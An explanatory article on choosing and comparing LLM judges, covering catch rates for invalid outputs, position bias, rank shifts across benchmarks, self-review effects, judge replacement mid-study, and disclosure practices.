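A developer who wants a judge to catch mistakes needs to know what share of invalid outputs it catches, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges. They accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A high Elo rating (a score based on wins against other models) didn't predict which models were good at checking. If 90% of outputs were valid, a judge with those rates would be right about 89% of the time, while a judge that approved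 everything would be right 90% of the time.

Repeatability is an even worse measure of accuracy. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges (0.192) and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 but a position bias of 0.125. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, where a model tends to repeat its answers, including its mistakes.

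The size of Qwen's position bias is uncertain. Qwen changed its verdict on only 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places. Without ties, that could move the first slot's win rate at most 9.5 points from 50%, so the 0.192 given for its bias may be the difference between the two slots' win rates rather than either slot's distance from 50%.

### How a leaderboard can hide unexplained verdicts

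A developer might also trust a judge because its verdicts produce a sensible leaderboard. Arena-Hard-Auto uses 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, and judges compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The resulting rankings correlate strongly with rankings from human votes.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at the individual verdicts behind such rankings. Four judges scored each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five scores $f_{ij}$:

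$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fitted better. On average, about 55% of the variance in the verdicts remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and about 90% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

Some of this variance may be legitimate. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion should count for each question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in an essay would be following those instructions, but an equation with one set of weights for every question would fit its verdicts poorly. All four judges are old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

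The benchmark then converts the verdicts into Elo-style scores. It turns them into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and gives each model $m$ a single strength $\theta_m$, so that

$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \sigma(\theta_m - \theta_n)$$

After this conversion, the criteria appeared to explain almost all of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.998). Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Part of the high $R^2$ comes from averaging over 500 questions. Averaging is harmless if the unexplained variance is independent noise, but not if it comes from a preference the rubric doesn't mention, such as a liking for headings. We can't tell from the high $R^2$ which is the case.

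A single strength per model also can't represent a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the formula gives all three the same strength and predicts that each model has a 50% chance of winning any match. Agreement on individual items is therefore more informative than a matching leaderboard for choosing a judge.

### Rankings on different benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ranked the same 21 judges by kappa on each of three benchmarks. MT-Bench records people's preferences, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. These are some of the ranks.

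| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Llama fell 15 places between benchmarks, from 5th to 20th, the largest shift of any judge (the paper's abstract gives 14 places). Eleven of the judges moved by at least four places.

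MT-Bench barely separates most of these judges. The judges ranked 5th to 17th all have kappas between 0.430 and 0.465. If the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons were independent, each kappa would have a 95% margin of about 0.03 either way, though differences between judges are somewhat more precise because they all saw the same pairs. Llama's 5th place therefore means little. Its 20th place on JudgeBench is much more informative, since it chose the right answer 66.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for MiniMax M2.7. Someone who used MT-Bench to pick a judge for checking facts could have chosen Llama over MiniMax and ended up with more than twice as many errors.

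Yang, Hou and Yang found no overall winner either. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on a sample from Chatbot Arena.

Judges' settings can differ even when the outputs and the standard are the same. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on one rule at a time and then on a whole set of rules containing it. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the full rulebook. Every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew, and the inconsistency nearly always made the judge more lenient. A benchmark that tests one rule at a time could therefore overstate how many violations a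 judge will catch with a long policy.

### When a setting affects judges unequally

A change of setting that lowers every judge's accuracy by 10 points leaves their order intact. Let $m_X$ and $m_Y$ be two judges' accuracies on the benchmark, with X ahead, and let $d_X$ and $d_Y$ be how much each changes in the new setting. Y overtakes X if

$$d_Y - d_X > m_X - m_Y$$

In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 started 8.0 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro but gained 12.0 points on it with the combined strategy, so Claude moved ahead.

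Built-in reasoning can also help some judges more than others. Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures into coding sessions and had judges score their severity in 2,904 records. High reasoning settings substantially improved small and mid-sized judges but made almost no difference to the most capable ones. Apollo Research suggests this may be because every judge already had to write a long, structured justification. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that had it, so their rankings may not apply when developers leave it on.

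### Judges that will review their own work

A fixed test set usually contains other models' outputs, placed in the user's message. When a judge instead reviews its own live outputs, it is the author, the draft may be in its own earlier turn, and the mistakes are ones it tends to make. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found in this setting varied between models and tasks, so it probably doesn't affect all judges equally.

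In an invented example, judge X has an AUROC of 0.97 on a fixed test set and judge Y has 0.94. When each reviews its own new drafts, X falls to 0.86 and Y to 0.92. The test-set ranking is therefore right for judging other models' work but wrong for self-review. How often this happens is unknown, because Khullar and colleagues didn't compare judges' rankings in the two settings.

Awuni and colleagues provide indirect evidence that authorship can affect some judges more than others. The judges favoured their own model families to different degrees, and changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. However, the answers were fixed, and no judge had just written them.

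Testing each judge on its own live drafts creates another confound, because the judges no longer evaluate the same drafts. Suppose 5% of judge X's drafts are faulty and X catches half of those, while 20% of judge Y's are faulty and Y catches 80%. Y has the higher catch rate, perhaps only because its mistakes are more obvious, but 4% of its drafts are faulty and go uncaught, compared with 2.5% of X's.

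The right comparison depends on what the developer is deciding. To choose one model that will both write and review, a developer can have each model do both jobs, then count the faulty outputs that remain and the good ones that its review rejected or broke. To find out which model reviews better, the developer must give both models the same drafts, including fresh ones written by each.

### Replacing a judge during a study

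Suppose a researcher grades system A in March and system B in June, and the provider retires the judge in between. Any difference between the scores includes the difference between the two judges. Yang, Hou and Yang call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases or fail on different questions, or the researcher's software may parse its replies differently.

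One study tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases as judges. It compared each model with the next size or release on three datasets, giving 18 comparisons. Only two showed a significant gain in accuracy after correction for multiple testing, both when Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it.

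Those releases are not necessarily interchangeable, because the test only compares how many verdicts the new judge corrects with how many it gets newly wrong. If it corrects 40 and gets 40 newly wrong, the test finds no difference even though 80 verdicts have changed. The ranking of the systems could still change if most of the corrections favour system A and most of the new mistakes count against system B.

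*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends having the old and new judges score a frozen set of outputs from the same field before the new judge scores anything important. The next table illustrates this with invented scores for three outputs that the old judge scored 6, 7 and 8.

| New judge's scores | What changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | The general level | Add 1 to the new scores |
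| 7, 6, 8 | The order | Score the earlier outputs again with the new judge |
| 7, 7, 7 | The ability to tell the outputs apart | Withhold the new scores |

Correcting for a difference in the general level of two judges' scores can't fix a difference in how they rank outputs, because the correction treats all outputs with the same score alike. A researcher also can't guess the correction from a judge's release date, since the study found that newer judges weren't consistently stricter or more lenient.

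If both judges are still available, the simplest solution is to finish the study with the old one or regrade everything with the new one. A researcher who relies on an online service should save the frozen outputs and the old judge's scores early. Regrading the outputs from time to time and comparing the scores would also help reveal unannounced updates.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both judges the same work under the same conditions, then varies the conditions that might change which one does better.

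| Part of the comparison | Hold fixed or vary | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Use the same texts for both judges, from several writers | Who wrote them and how many were faulty |
| Prompt and reference material | Use the same for both, then try a second wording | The full prompt, including any names or earlier scores |
| Answer order | Show every pair in both orders | The flip rate and the favoured slot |
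| Place of the draft | Keep it the same, then test the arrangement planned for real use | Whether the draft was in the judge's own earlier turn |
| Model settings | Match the number of votes and use the intended reasoning effort | Version, date of access, temperature and cost |
| Labels | Use the same labels for both | Agreement between labellers, kappa and both error rates |
| Unreadable replies | Apply the same rule to both | How many there were and how they were scored |

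The last row can matter a lot. When Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, pairs that included Qwen3-1.7B were up to 31.7 points more accurate in their final verdicts than in the first round. But the software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and kept no count of such replies, so some of the gain could have come from judges giving a readable answer on a later attempt.

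Using the same prompt for both judges can still be unfair, because the prompt may suit one of them better. A developer who plans to tune the prompt can give each judge the same tuning budget and compare the results on new outputs. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to disclose the models, prompts and settings they tried, as well as the final choice. Its 45 questions are divided among five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, early testing, the final setup and its evaluation. It also asks for results broken down by group and a plan to re-evaluate judges that remain in use.

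Chehbouni and colleagues warn against assuming that a judge validated in one study will work in another. They based the cards on a review of earlier research and didn't test whether completing them improves evaluations. The cards would still help readers see whether a published ranking applies to a new setting.

Google published shorter guidance in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends repeating judgments, measuring agreement with human experts after correcting for chance, using separate evaluators for separate criteria, and having at least two models judge the same output. Separate evaluators may stop good formatting from raising a score for accuracy. But repeated judgments wouldn't have revealed Qwen 3 8B's position bias, and agreement between models is limited evidence that a judgment is correct, since all nine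 of Kohli's judges sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

### When to rank judges separately for each setting

A single ranking is enough if the same judge leads in every setting that matters to the developer. If different judges lead in different settings and the differences are larger than the noise, each setting needs its own ranking. Judges should share a rank where the differences between them could easily be noise.

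An overall average can be useful if one judge must grade everything, but it should weight each task by its share of the work. Suppose judge X is five points more accurate on code and judge Y is three points more accurate on summaries. If 90% of the work is code and the rest is summaries, X is 4.2 points better overall, but if those shares are reversed, Y is 2.2 points better. A developer who can use both judges doesn't need the average, because X can grade the code and Y the summaries.

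*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 evaluators that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, used to look for problems such as unsafe replies. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The company then chose a model for each evaluator separately, softened the rubrics, and required several runs of the judge to agree before flagging a reply. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures. Russell reports only the combined effect of the three changes, so it isn't clear how much the choice of models contributed.

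Even for the same outputs, the best judge can depend on how the developer uses the scores. Apollo Research found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give failures higher severity scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus did. This difference matters more to a developer who sends every session above a fixed score to human review than to one who reviews the 50 worst sessions each day.
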